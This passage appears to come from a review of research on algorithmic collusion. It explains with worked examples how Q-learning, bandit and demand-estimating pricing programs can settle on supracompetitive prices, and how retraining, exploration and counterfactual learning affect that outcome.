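The programs' learned strategies avoid this trap, at least on average, because the response is graded. The lower the last price, the more each program produces, but the increase is small enough for the price to rise in the next period. The programs respond less to this higher price, and the price war fades until output returns to its original level. The current price therefore indicates how far the price war has progressed.

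Suppose demand stays at 300 and each firm produces 136 minus 0.4 times the last price. The firms can stay at an output of 80 each and a price of 140. If one firm produces 100 for a single period, the price falls to 120. Both firms then produce 88, which brings the price to 124, and then 86.4, which brings it to 127.2. The gap between the price and 140 shrinks by a fifth each period. The firm that overproduced gains 800 at first and then loses about 940 in discounted later profits, so overproducing is unprofitable.

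If the gap halved each period instead, the later losses would total only about 240, and overproducing would be profitable. Even with the slower recovery, overproducing would be profitable if the increase were 10 units rather than 20, since it would bring in 500 and cost about 390. Cheating can therefore be profitable even when it provokes a visible response.

Calzolari and colleagues forced one program to overproduce. Output rose and then gradually returned to its earlier level. The response was harsher when demand was low, because the resulting price was too low for weak demand alone to explain. Weak demand also set off price wars when neither program had overproduced, as in Green and Porter's model. But the paper does not report whether the forced increase lost money, or how often each program was playing a best reply. The learned strategies also varied a great deal between sessions, so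 the average response may not describe any particular pair.

These programs are candidates for tacit collusion because their shared state lets each firm's output affect what the other does next. It is still unclear whether this response deters cheating. When prices were visible, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable deviations in nearly every pair, even though the response to a price cut looked like punishment. Calzolari and colleagues did not run a comparable test.

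The coordination also depended less on a particular partner than in the 2020 experiments. When the team repeated its re-matching test, the profit gain fell from 75% to about 40%, then recovered to above 60% within a few thousand periods. In 2020 it had fallen to about 20%. A state with 37 possible values probably leaves less room to adapt to one rival's behavior than a state with 225, although the two markets also differ in other ways.

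### When the signal is too noisy to use

With the five demand levels, the programs kept a profit gain of 72% even though they responded much less to the price. Their average output hardly changed at relatively high prices and rose only slightly at lower ones. Something other than punishment may account for part of that profit.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found such an alternative in a simulated financial market. Several Q-learners receive information about an asset's value and trade on it, alongside noise traders who place random orders. A Q-learner that trades aggressively can earn more in the current period, but its trades move the price, which reduces the others' profits. Trading cautiously therefore corresponds to restricting output. The state contains the previous market price and the asset's previous and current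 values, so a Q-learner can respond to how much the price moved relative to the value.

When prices were informative, the programs learned a version of Green and Porter's strategy, trading cautiously after moderate price movements and aggressively after large ones. Early on, aggressive trading looked best to each program because the others were still acting at random. Once they all traded aggressively, the estimated value of doing so fell. Through occasional exploration, the programs then learned that cautious trading earned more after moderate price movements. Cautious trading also leads to moderate price movements, so the programs kept returning to the states in which they had learned to be cautious.

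When heavy random trading obscured the price, this pattern broke down, but profits stayed above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute the remaining excess profits to a learning bias. If an aggressive trade coincides with bad luck, its Q-value drops and the program stops choosing it, so the low estimate is never corrected. Estimates inflated by good luck do get corrected, because the program repeats those trades. Over time, the programs discard aggressive trades that would have been profitable.

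Only the price-trigger strategy could be tacit collusion, because the learning bias produces supracompetitive profits without the programs responding to one another. High profits in a noisy market therefore do not show that the programs are using the signal. Calzolari and colleagues' results with larger shocks could reflect both the strategy and the bias.

### Programs that see only their own past price

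Courthoud gave the learners no signal of the rival's price. The market is the same as in the 2020 experiments, except that there are only five prices and the products are closer substitutes, so a lower price attracts more of the rival's customers. With five prices, a blind learner's table has just 25 entries. Over 100 runs, prices and profits still ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

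Such prices are not an equilibrium in the two-price game, and the same holds in any market whose one-period game has only one equilibrium. A blind rival whose learning has stopped will charge some sequence r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub> and so on, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm charges p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and so on, its total profit is

π(p<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>) + δ π(p<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>) + δ² π(p<sub>3</sub>, r<sub>3</sub>) + …

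Each price the firm sets affects its profit only in that period. The firm therefore does best by choosing, in every period, the price that earns the most against the rival's price in that period. In equilibrium the rival does the same, so the two prices are best replies to each other and form an equilibrium of the one-period game. If the competitive outcome is the only such equilibrium, both firms must charge the competitive price in every period.

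With continuous prices, the market has a single one-period equilibrium. A price grid can add others nearby, because firms have to round their prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* found that in the 2020 market with 20 prices, the most profitable one-period equilibrium had a profit gain of only 4.3%. With five prices, firms may have to round by more, so the argument alone does not settle Courthoud's case.

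To test this directly, Courthoud let both programs settle, then reset one program's exploration rate to its starting value and had that program learn again while its rival's strategy stayed frozen. The retrained program found a more profitable strategy, so its old strategy had not been a best reply, and the earlier supracompetitive prices were not an equilibrium.

The programs miss the better reply because of the self-punishment that Courthoud observed. After a program cuts its price, it goes on to charge even lower prices, which reduce its own profit. It therefore assigns a low value to the cut, although the rival did not cause the losses. The program has to explore twice in a row to learn that it should cut its price and then stay there. With ε at 1% and five prices, it makes that particular pair of choices about once in 250,000 periods. Both programs also stop exploring at the same time,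 so neither is still exploring when the other's strategy becomes predictable enough to exploit.

The inability to see rivals' prices also explains why the programs that Eschenbaum and colleagues tested kept their high prices against unfamiliar rivals. Once its strategy is frozen, a program that can't see rivals' prices charges the same sequence of prices from a given starting price, whoever its opponent is. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs keep learning against the new rivals, profits were lower than with frozen strategies.

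### What retraining can and cannot detect

Courthoud proposes retraining as a general test for collusion, instead of judging a program by whether it uses rivals' prices. Retraining also raised profits for programs that saw each other's past prices, but not for a program whose rival always charged the competitive price.

The test detects strategies that a rival can exploit, which is not the same as collusion. If two firms both play grim trigger, retraining one of them does not raise its profit, because keeping its price high is already the best reply. The test would therefore miss the most stable form of collusion. If retraining does raise a firm's profit, the prices are not an equilibrium, which is evidence against collusion under the reward-punishment definition.

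The test is also hard to carry out, because it requires every other firm in the market to stop adjusting its program. Courthoud tried a version that needs only one firm's records. For each combination of last price and new price, it takes the most recent profit and the state that followed, then computes the strategy that would have been best if those observations still held. The new strategies led to more competitive prices, both for blind learners and for programs that observed their rivals' prices. The blind learners' profits tended to rise, though the results were noisy, while the other programs did not earn significantly more. Courthoud suggests that those programs had overfitted to the records.

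### Programs that update at different times

All of these programs act simultaneously. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, two programs instead update their prices at random times, each on its own schedule. Whenever one updates, there is a fixed probability that the other updates at the same moment. At a probability of 1 they always update together, and at 0 they update independently. Each program keeps its price fixed between updates and learns from its average profit over that interval.

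The paper compares three kinds of state in the 2020 market:

- **No state.** The programs are memoryless learners with 20 prices, and they keep exploring at a constant rate.
- **The rival's average price.** The state holds the program's own last price and the average price its rival charged since the program's last update, rounded to a grid of 15 prices.
- **The rival's current price.** The state holds the program's own last price and what the rival is charging at the moment of the update.

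When the programs always update together, the two versions with a state are identical and match the design of the 2020 experiments.

Without a state, the profit gain was close to the competitive level when the programs never updated together, and it increased with the probability that they did. The paper explains this with a two-price example. Programs that update together can abandon the low price at the same moment. Both then profit from the high price and keep choosing it, which economists call spontaneous coupling. If only one program updates, it raises its price while its rival's is still low, earns little, and returns to the low price.

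In one demonstration, two such programs alternated between high and low prices over 100,000 simultaneous updates. The experimenters then switched them to updating on independent clocks. The programs' Q-values declined steadily, and both ended up charging the low price most of the time. The high prices before the switch were supracompetitive, but they were not tacit collusion, because neither program could respond to the other's past prices.

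Programs that saw their rival's current price still earned high profits when they updated independently. To look for punishment, the experimenters forced random price cuts and recorded how both prices moved afterwards. They then applied a clustering method to these reactions and those of untrained programs, without labelling which were which. The method consistently separated the two groups for programs that saw the current price, whatever the timing.

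These programs are therefore candidates for tacit collusion, but the evidence has the same gap as the earlier tests with visible prices. Comparing trained with untrained programs shows that not just any pair of Q-tables would produce the pattern. It does not show that price cuts were unprofitable. The experimenters also did not check whether price increases led to the same reaction, and they ran only ten pairs of programs for each timing.

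With the rival's average price as the state, high profits depended on the programs updating together. When they mostly updated separately, the clustering method detected hardly any punishment, and the profit gain was barely above that of programs playing at random. Two firms that pick prices at random still average a profit gain of roughly 50%, because 13 of the 15 prices on the grid are above the competitive price. Profits in this condition can therefore be well above the competitive level without any coordination.

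An average doesn't show when a price changed. It barely moves if a rival cuts its price shortly before the program updates, and it is still low if the rival has already reversed an earlier cut. The market price in Calzolari and colleagues' experiments is also an imperfect signal, yet the programs using it reached a profit gain of 76%. One likely reason for the difference is that both firms observe the same market price, whereas each program computes its own average over its own interval. One program can then start a price war even though the other's average gives no reason for one. Green and Porter's model requires a signal that all firms observe, because firms need to agree on whether a price war is under way.

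## Why can learners without memory settle on high prices?

Memoryless learners can settle on high prices because each program's estimate of a price's profit depends on what its rival was charging when the program last tried that price. If two programs tend to change their prices together, each has mostly tried its high price while its rival's price was high and its low price while its rival's was low. Both programs then estimate that the high price is more profitable, although either would earn more in any single period by undercutting the other.

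Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, found supracompetitive profits in a market where firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4, so firms collude by producing less than the competitive quantity. The programs experimented less and less over a million periods. Waltman, in *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, a thesis that reprints the study, gives these averages for total output at a learning rate of 0.5:

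| Firms | Competitive output | No memory | Memory, only current profit counts | Memory, future profits count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

The monopoly output is 18 in every row. Programs without memory always produced far less than the competitive quantity, and with four or five firms they produced less than either kind of program with memory. Their profit gain was about 74% with two firms and 83% with six. Programs without memory cannot retaliate, so a threat of punishment cannot explain these results.

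### Leaving the competitive outcome together

Waltman and Kaymak proved a result for two firms that choose between the competitive output and one lower output. Take 12 units each, the competitive choice in their market, and 10 units each:

- if both produce 10, each earns 160;
- if both produce 12, each earns 144;
- if one produces 10 and the other 12, they earn 140 and 168.

Suppose both programs produce 12 and earn 144 each. A program that tries 10 alone earns 140 and returns to 12. If both try 10 in the same period, each earns 160. With a learning rate above 0.2, this raises each program's estimate for 10 from 140 to more than 144, and both keep producing 10.

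Depending on how they explore, the programs can find the low output more often than they leave it, even though finding it takes a joint experiment and leaving it takes only a single one. Waltman and Kaymak used logit exploration, in which a program tries the worse-looking action less often as the gap between its two profit estimates grows. When both programs produce 12, the estimates differ by at most about 4. When both produce 10, they differ by about 16, because each program's estimate for 12 is still the 144 that output earned. With an experimentation parameter of 2, both programs leave 12 together about once in 70 periods, while one or the other leaves 10 only about once in 1,500. As experimentation fades to zero, the share of time that both spend at 10 approaches 100%.

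This argument fails if programs experiment at a fixed rate, because one program experimenting alone is then always more likely than programs experimenting at the same time. Waltman reports that fixed-rate programs mostly ended up at the competitive output. But they can also reach high prices in another way, without joint experiments.

### Spontaneous coupling, step by step

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analysed spontaneous coupling in memoryless Q-learners that explore epsilon-greedily at a fixed rate. The coupling arises because a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it took, so its estimate for the other action can go out of date.

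In this example of the two-price game, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95. Each program values the high price at 200 and the low price at 80, and each value is correct if both programs charge that price forever. While both charge the high price, each update gives 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200, so the values don't change.

Now firm A experiments with the low price while firm B charges high. A earns 14, so the new estimate is 14 + 0.95 × 200 = 204, and Q(low) rises from 80 to 92.4. Each further successful undercut closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 204. If Q(high) stays at 200, the low price overtakes it after 33 undercuts. B has been experimenting too, and by then has undercut A 31 times. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the small losses that each program's experiments cause the other. The programs then go through the following steps without any further experiments:

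| Period | Prices (A, B) | Profits (A, B) | A's Q(high), Q(low) afterwards | B's Q(high), Q(low) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 200.00, 200.17 | 200.00, 199.27 |
| 1 | low, high | 14, 1 | 200.00, 200.57 | 199.10, 199.27 |
| 2 | low, low | 4, 4 | 200.00, 199.96 | 199.10, 198.67 |
| 3 | high, high | 10, 10 | 200.00, 199.96 | 199.10, 198.67 |

In period 1, A undercuts because its estimate for the low price is now higher than its estimate for the high price. B earns only 1, so its estimate for the high price falls and it switches to the low price too. In period 2, both earn 4, and each program's estimate for the low price drops below its estimate for the high price. They then return to the high price together.

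A's estimate for the high price stayed at 200 because A never charged that price while B was charging low. If it had, it would have earned 1. Against a rival that always charges low, the high price is worth only 77 to a firm that returns to the low price afterwards. To learn this, A would have to try the high price repeatedly while both firms are charging low, but those phases are short and A rarely experiments. The next phase of undercutting comes sooner than the first because A's two estimates now differ by only 0.04.

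Prices fall after an undercut and then recover, much as they do between programs with memory when one is forced to cut its price. Here, though, B lowers its price only because its own profits have changed its estimates.

### When coupling lasts

To analyse these cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza let updates become more frequent and each one smaller. In the limit, the random jumps average out and the estimates follow differential equations. While both programs prefer the high price, the equations are

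dQ(high)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) [expected profit from high + δQ(high) − Q(high)]

dQ(low)/dt = α(ε/2) [expected profit from low + δQ(high) − Q(low)]

The factors in front of the brackets show how often the program charges each price. When both programs prefer the high price and ε is 10%, the program updates its value estimate for the high price 19 times as often as its estimate for the low one. When both prefer the low price, the ratio is reversed.

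Coupling lasts when each phase pushes the estimates back toward the other phase. In the high-price phase, successful experiments raise Q(low) until it catches up with Q(high). In the low-price phase, Q(low) falls quickly while Q(high) hardly moves. The estimates therefore stay where the two prices look equally good, and the programs charge each of them part of the time. In the continuous-time limit, these cycles shrink to a single point.

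Banchio and Mantegazza proved this for a game in which two players each hold two dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, but both do better if both invest. If the two programs start with identical estimates, lasting cooperation is possible only when

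ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The limit on ε is about 18% for g = 1.2 and 67% for g = 1.8. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 10% or less. The same calculation for the two-price game gives a limit of about 39%. With ε at 10%, the programs prefer the high price about 96% of the time.

Even when exploration is below the limit, some starting estimates lead to the competitive outcome. In the two-price game, this happens when programs start with estimates of 80 for the low price and 77 for the high price, because they have no outdated, favorable estimate of the high price to draw them back to it. The proof also requires the programs to start with identical estimates. Without them, the equations behave chaotically, although in simulations the programs spent about as much time cooperating as the formula predicts. The programs must also update at the same time, since the high prices of memoryless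 programs largely disappear when each updates on its own schedule.

### Learning from prices not charged

Coupling depends on outdated estimates, so a program that updates every price in every period should avoid it. In the two-price game, such a program would also calculate what the price it didn't charge would have earned against the rival's actual price. The low price earns 4 more than the high price if the rival charges high, and 3 more if the rival charges low. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves Q(low) − Q(high) a tenth of the way toward 4 or 3, so the difference eventually becomes positive and stays positive, whatever the rival does. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that when one action is always strictly best, a broad class of learners will learn to choose that action if they update all actions at the same speed.

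Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, measured the difference in a market with two sellers of identical products. Each unit costs 2, the monopoly price is 10, and the buyer chooses the cheaper seller. The sellers choose from 100 prices, so the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13. The programs had no memory, gave no weight to future profits and always charged the price with the highest estimate. In 100 runs:

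- programs that learned only from the price they charged ended at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06;
- programs that also learned what every other price would have earned ended at 2.13 in every run, after about 105 periods instead of up to 4,600.

These programs settled on one price instead of cycling. Their profit estimates started between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of 8, so whenever a price earned less than estimated, they tried another. A seller earned nothing when its rival undercut it, and its estimate for that price kept falling. Eventually both sellers charged the same high price, and each earned more from half the market at that price than it estimated it would earn at any other, so neither tried another price again. In one run, they settled at 8.89.

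In 2023, Calvano and colleagues attributed spurious high prices to inflated starting values. Asker and colleagues tested random exploration, but added it to the same starting values. When the programs experimented for 10,000 periods, the median final price fell as experimentation increased, but only to 4.15, even when about 40% of choices were still random at the end. Adding sellers lowered prices more. Final prices were above the competitive level in all runs with two sellers, 71.5% with three, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten. In Waltman and Kaymak's market, however, six firms still earned most of the monopoly profit, so the effect of adding firms depends on the market and how the programs explore.

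Asker and colleagues also gave the programs a record of last period's prices. Among programs that learned only from the price they charged, this raised the median price from 8.34 to 8.75 when future profits had no weight, and the median reached 10 when the discount factor was 0.95. Most of the increase above the competitive price therefore did not require a punishment scheme. But once the programs had memory and future profits had weight, learning from prices they had not charged no longer restored competition, and the median price was 6.25. A program can calculate what a price cut would have earned today, but its estimate of later profits can still be out of date.

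Full calculations of this kind require the rival's price and a model of demand. Hiding rivals' prices works against high prices by preventing programs from retaliating, but it can also help sustain them by withholding the information that would correct the programs' estimates.

A program can partly work out what other prices would have earned without seeing its rival's price. Asker and colleagues told their program only that a seller cannot sell more by raising its price, or less by lowering it. After each sale, the program could then rule out some of its estimates for other prices. In the market without memory, no run ended above 3.84. In auctions, the organiser can supply the missing information instead. Banchio and Mantegazza point to Google's display advertising auctions, where Google tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won. A bidder can use this to work out what other bids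 would have earned, without seeing all its rivals' bids.

### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a related finding for programs that operate batteries, buying and selling stored electricity, and learn from past market prices and their own payoffs. The paper concludes that seemingly collusive behaviour could come from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. Because the programs observe past prices, the study does not isolate learning without memory, but it suggests that poor exploration also matters when programs have some information about the market.

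Prices depend on what a program learns from each sale as well as on how much it explores. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, a program that chooses at random often enough eventually learns the advantage of the low price, but with g = 1.8 it would have to do so in two-thirds of periods. Asker and colleagues found that high prices could persist through thousands of experiments. Building downward-sloping demand into the program lowered prices more than any amount of random exploration they tried, because the program could then learn about several prices from each sale.

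### Bandit rules with and without randomness

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studies bandit algorithms that value each action by the average profit it has earned so far. Each algorithm compares these averages and has no information that a rival exists.

In the two-price game, let m<sub>H</sub> be the share of a program's high-price periods in which its rival also charged high, and m<sub>L</sub> the share of its low-price periods in which the rival also charged low. The high price then averages 1 + 9m<sub>H</sub>, and the low price averages 14 − 10m<sub>L</sub>. The high price looks better when

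9m<sub>H</sub> + 10m<sub>L</sub> > 13

The left side is 9.5 if the programs choose independently at random, because both shares are then one half, and 19 if their choices always match. Douglas and colleagues call this matching "synchronicity" and prove that high prices cannot look better unless the programs' choices are positively correlated.

The outcome therefore depends on how much randomness the programs use:

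- **Constant epsilon-greedy exploration.** The programs never settle on the high price in the long run. Their independent experiments keep producing mismatched prices, which show that undercutting pays.
- **Exploration that fades out.** The programs sometimes settle on the high price, depending on which prices happened to coincide early on. If both choose at random for a fixed time and then commit to the better average, the chance that both commit to the high price falls exponentially with the length of the trial.
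- **Deterministic rules.** Two copies of the same rule always settle on the high price. One example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to the average of each action, larger for actions it has tried less often. Two identical copies receive the same profits and make the same choices, so they compare 10 with 4 and never observe a successful undercut.

The first result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose programs also explore at a constant rate. But their programs have a constant learning rate, so a few periods of joint undercutting can always overturn an estimate. A program that averages its whole history gives each new observation less weight than the last. Douglas and colleagues also count only a lasting preference for the high price as collusion, which excludes the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza found.

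In pricing games with many prices, Bichler and colleagues found that most bandit algorithms reached the competitive price or one close to it. High prices persisted mainly when a few sellers all used the same version of UCB or Q-learning. Identical programs are therefore a risk, but the two-price results overstate how often bandit algorithms produce high prices. A related correlation can arise when sellers estimate demand as if they had no rivals.

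### Would a competent firm switch?

Calvano and colleagues objected in 2020 that firms would soon discard programs that grossly fail to optimise. Undercutting is indeed very profitable against a rival whose price stays fixed at the high level, but a rival that keeps learning will not keep its price fixed.

Suppose that, at the start of the table above, firm A replaces its program with one that always charges low. If B stops experimenting, its two estimates fall together, and it keeps switching between the prices. At first B charges high in about two periods out of five. A earns 14 in those periods and 4 in the others, an average of 8. In total, the new program is worth about 166 to A, while keeping the old one was worth nearly 200. B's learning therefore makes the change unprofitable, even though B has no punishment strategy.

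The result would be different if B still valued the low price at 80. If B did not experiment, it would then keep charging the high price for about 220 periods, and A's switch would be worth almost 280. Whether A profits from switching thus depends on B's estimates, which A cannot see.

Asker and colleagues simulated markets in which only one of the two sellers learns from the prices it did not charge. With identical products, both sellers ended at 2.13, where each would earn about 0.07 per period. Two simpler programs reached a median price of 8.34, where each would earn about 3.17. With slightly different products, the median prices were 3.69 for the better-informed program and 4.10 for its rival, instead of 8.59 for both. At those medians, the better-informed seller's profit would be about 1.4 instead of 3.3. These comparisons leave out anything a seller earned by undercutting before prices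 settled, so a very impatient firm might still gain from the better-informed program.

A's owner might not discover the problem by testing the low price. A one-period trial yields a profit of 14, but a longer trial against the coupled rival yields an average of about 8, which seems like a good reason to return to the high price. To recognise that the original program's estimate for the low price was wrong, the owner would need to know what the rival was charging and how it would have behaved otherwise.

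Ordinary good practice in algorithm design may not prevent high prices either. A program that explores at a constant rate keeps losing profit to random choices even after it has found the best action, so a designer who thinks of the market as a fixed environment would prefer exploration that fades out or a deterministic rule like UCB. Douglas and colleagues point out that these rules, which are better for a single decision-maker, are the ones that can settle on high prices.

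*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* cites work by Ibrahim Abada and co-authors in which more advanced algorithms outperformed Q-learning without colluding. When Bichler and colleagues combined different algorithms in one market, including UCB, prices quickly fell to the competitive level. High prices among memoryless programs can therefore persist even when a firm looks for higher profits, but a rival could bring them down by choosing a different program for some other reason, such as faster learning.

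## What happens when sellers estimate demand as if they had no rivals?

Sellers that leave rivals out of their demand estimates can settle at the competitive price, below it, or as high as the monopoly price. The outcome depends mainly on whether they keep experimenting independently of each other. Prices approach the competitive level if they do, but often stay above it if their experiments fade or stop.

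Each of these sellers fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, whereas a memoryless Q-learner keeps a separate estimate for each price. The seller charges the price that looks most profitable on the curve, records the resulting sales and fits the curve again. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, note that such models are common in revenue management. Some researchers had conjectured that the models account for competition anyway, because the sales data come from competitive markets.

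### How leaving out a rival raises the price

Consider a market that Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, use in their simulations. Two firms have no costs, and a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells

q = 1 − p + 0.5r

The competitive price is 2/3, at which each firm earns about 0.44. The monopoly price is 1, at which each earns 0.50.

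Suppose each firm has charged 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. What a firm infers from its sales depends on how its rival's price moved:

| Rival's price | Average sales at 0.6 | Average sales at 0.8 | Fitted demand | Firm's next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the firm's | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 − 0.5p | 1.00 |
| Moved independently | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.35 − p | 0.68 |
| Moved the opposite way | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.7 − 1.5p | 0.57 |

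When the rival's price matches, raising the price by 0.2 costs the firm only 0.1 in sales, half of what it would lose if the rival's price stayed put. The firm doesn't know that its rival became more expensive at the same time, so it concludes that its customers care little about price. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In this market,

fitted slope = −1 + 0.5c

where c is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the firm's own price. It measures how much the rival's price tends to rise when the firm's own price rises by 1. In the three rows of the table, c is 1, 0 and −1.

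New sales data may not correct the mistake. If both firms charge 1, each sells 0.5, as the fitted curve 1 − 0.5p predicts, and earns 0.5. Either firm could earn 0.56 by cutting its price to 0.75, so the high price is not an equilibrium. No threat of retaliation supports it either, but neither firm expects to gain from the cut because the curve predicts earnings of only 0.47.

### Many possible resting prices

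Cooper and colleagues studied two such sellers, varying what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand. Prices converged to the competitive level in some cases, to the cooperative level in others, and in the rest to one of many possible limits, depending on the initial conditions. Some of these limits left both sellers better off than competition would, so data from a competitive market do not reliably correct for leaving competitors out of the model.

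The many limits appear when sellers have to estimate both the intercept and the slope of demand. According to Baek and colleagues, Cooper's team showed this by constructing short price histories, without random demand, that freeze prices at a chosen target. In the example market, suppose both firms' past prices average p and have the same variance. Each firm's fitted curve then leads it to charge p again if

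p = 2 ÷ (3 − c)

This gives a price of 0.5 for c = −1, the competitive price of 2/3 for c = 0, 0.8 for c = 0.5 and the monopoly price for c = 1. Once both firms charge p in every period, their prices stop varying, so c never changes. The construction shows which prices can last, but not how likely firms are to reach them.

### How experiments become correlated

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, found that pricing algorithms can produce the correlation themselves. Their sellers used the UCB bandit rule, which estimates a profit for each price instead of fitting a demand curve. It too treats the effect of the rival's price as random noise.

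The sellers chose among 91 prices. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. Over two million periods, prices depended on how much random noise there was in profits. With the most noise, the median price was 0.47, and the two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of simulations. With the least noise, the median was 0.75, and prices were that close in 69% of simulations. When the sellers instead picked a random price 1% of the time, the median stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

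Without noise, identical UCB sellers settle on the high price even if they start at different prices. In the two-price game, suppose one seller charges the high price and the other the low price in the first period, and they swap in the second. Each has then earned 1 from the high price and 14 from the low one, so their records match from the third period on. Both charge the low price until UCB's bonus for less-tried prices leads them to try the high one at the same time. Random demand shocks give the sellers different records, which is why noise lowers prices.

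Hansen and colleagues also looked for this pattern among the top two sellers of 830 products on Amazon. When a product's daily number of new reviews varied least, a rough sign of steady demand, the two sellers' prices tended to be more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. Hansen and colleagues do not attribute the pattern to their mechanism, since they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs. Shared cost changes would also make prices move together.

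### Fading and persistent exploration

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who estimate demand from noisy data and keep experimenting with their prices. In their model, each seller's demand is a linear function of all sellers' prices plus a random shock. Each period, a seller fits its demand model to all past data, calculates the price that would maximise its revenue, and adds a small random amount to that price. The random amounts are independent across sellers.

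An oblivious seller relates its sales only to its own price. An informed seller also includes its rivals' past prices, and expects each rival's next price to equal that rival's past average. Neither type sees its rivals' sales.

Wu and Zeevi cite earlier proofs that a monopolist's total price variation should grow roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so its price experiments should shrink over time. When two sellers followed such a schedule, each ignoring the other, one simulated run ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price, and a third in between.

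Fading exploration does not determine where prices end up, because sellers also change their prices whenever their estimates change. These changes can be correlated between sellers, and shrinking experiments may never produce enough independent variation to outweigh them. Wu and Zeevi prove that average prices still converge if total variation grows fast enough to average out the demand shocks but clearly slower than time. The limit differs from run to run. With two sellers, it has to satisfy two equations in four unknowns (the two prices and each seller's value of c), and a continuum of prices does so, as in the noise-free case that Cooper and colleagues analysed.

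With persistent exploration, the random amounts never shrink. They keep adding to each price's variance but, on average, add nothing to the covariance. In the example market, suppose 100 periods of matching prices are followed by 900 periods of independent experiments with the same spread. Then c drops from 1 to about 0.1, and the price at which both firms could settle drops from 1 to about 0.69. The two prices fall together, which slows this process, but the independent experiments continue after prices stop falling.

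Wu and Zeevi prove that prices, apart from the random amounts, converge to the competitive level if exploration is strong enough relative to the feedback from omitted prices. This condition is far stricter than necessary in practice, since all 18 configurations they simulated moved toward the competitive outcome despite violating it by one to two orders of magnitude. Without assuming the condition, they also show that the competitive outcome is the only resting point of the averaged dynamics and that prices return to it after small disturbances.

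### Why informed sellers do better

A seller that never stops exploring keeps losing profit. An informed seller can avoid most of this loss because its model separates the effect of rivals' prices from the effect of its own, so it can gradually reduce its experiments and still learn its true demand.

Wu and Zeevi turn this into a game in which each of two sellers chooses whether to be oblivious or informed. In a simulated market with a competitive revenue of about 3.19 per period, a seller earned on average:

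| Own choice | Rival oblivious | Rival informed |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 2.99 to 3.16, depending on exploration | 3.09 |
| Informed | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Using a rival's prices is the dominant choice because an informed seller earns more whether or not its rival is informed too. If both sellers are informed, prices converge to the competitive level. The informed seller earns more here because it avoids losing profit to endless exploration, and its advantage would grow if it could forecast better. When it perfectly foresaw its oblivious rival's price, including the random part, it earned 3.41. The rival also charged more in that case, because the informed seller's reactions made the two prices move together.

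The dominance result assumes that oblivious sellers explore persistently. Wu and Zeevi defend this assumption by arguing that sellers have an incentive to out-explore each other, a process they call a spiral-up. If one seller's prices vary much more than its rivals', its value of c approaches zero because the variance of its own prices is in the denominator. It then learns the best reply to its rivals' long-run prices, while the rivals generally keep making costly mistakes. Each seller therefore has a reason to explore more than the others, until all of them explore at a constant rate.

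Mistakes in this argument are measured by regret, the gap between a seller's revenue and what it would have earned with the best reply to its rivals' prices. Lower regret can come with lower revenue. In the example market, two firms that both charge 1 earn 0.50 each, with a regret of 0.06. At the competitive price they have no regret but earn 0.44 each. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, two oblivious sellers whose exploration faded at the same rate usually ended above the competitive price. When one explored much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. A seller that starts the spiral could therefore lower its own revenue.

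The game also leaves out the case where both sellers are oblivious and let their exploration fade. In the table's market, they could each earn up to about 3.91 by settling at the collusive price. Wu and Zeevi consider such outcomes fragile because they depend on the sellers exploring at similar rates. That is a good reason to doubt that firms could plan on them, but two firms following the same textbook advice for monopolists might well explore at similar rates.

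### When experiments stop early

Baek and colleagues study sellers that experiment only in an initial phase, when they charge independent random prices. This phase could represent earlier manual pricing. Each seller then charges the price that is best according to its fitted demand curve. Prices can end up high even though the initial experiments are uncorrelated.

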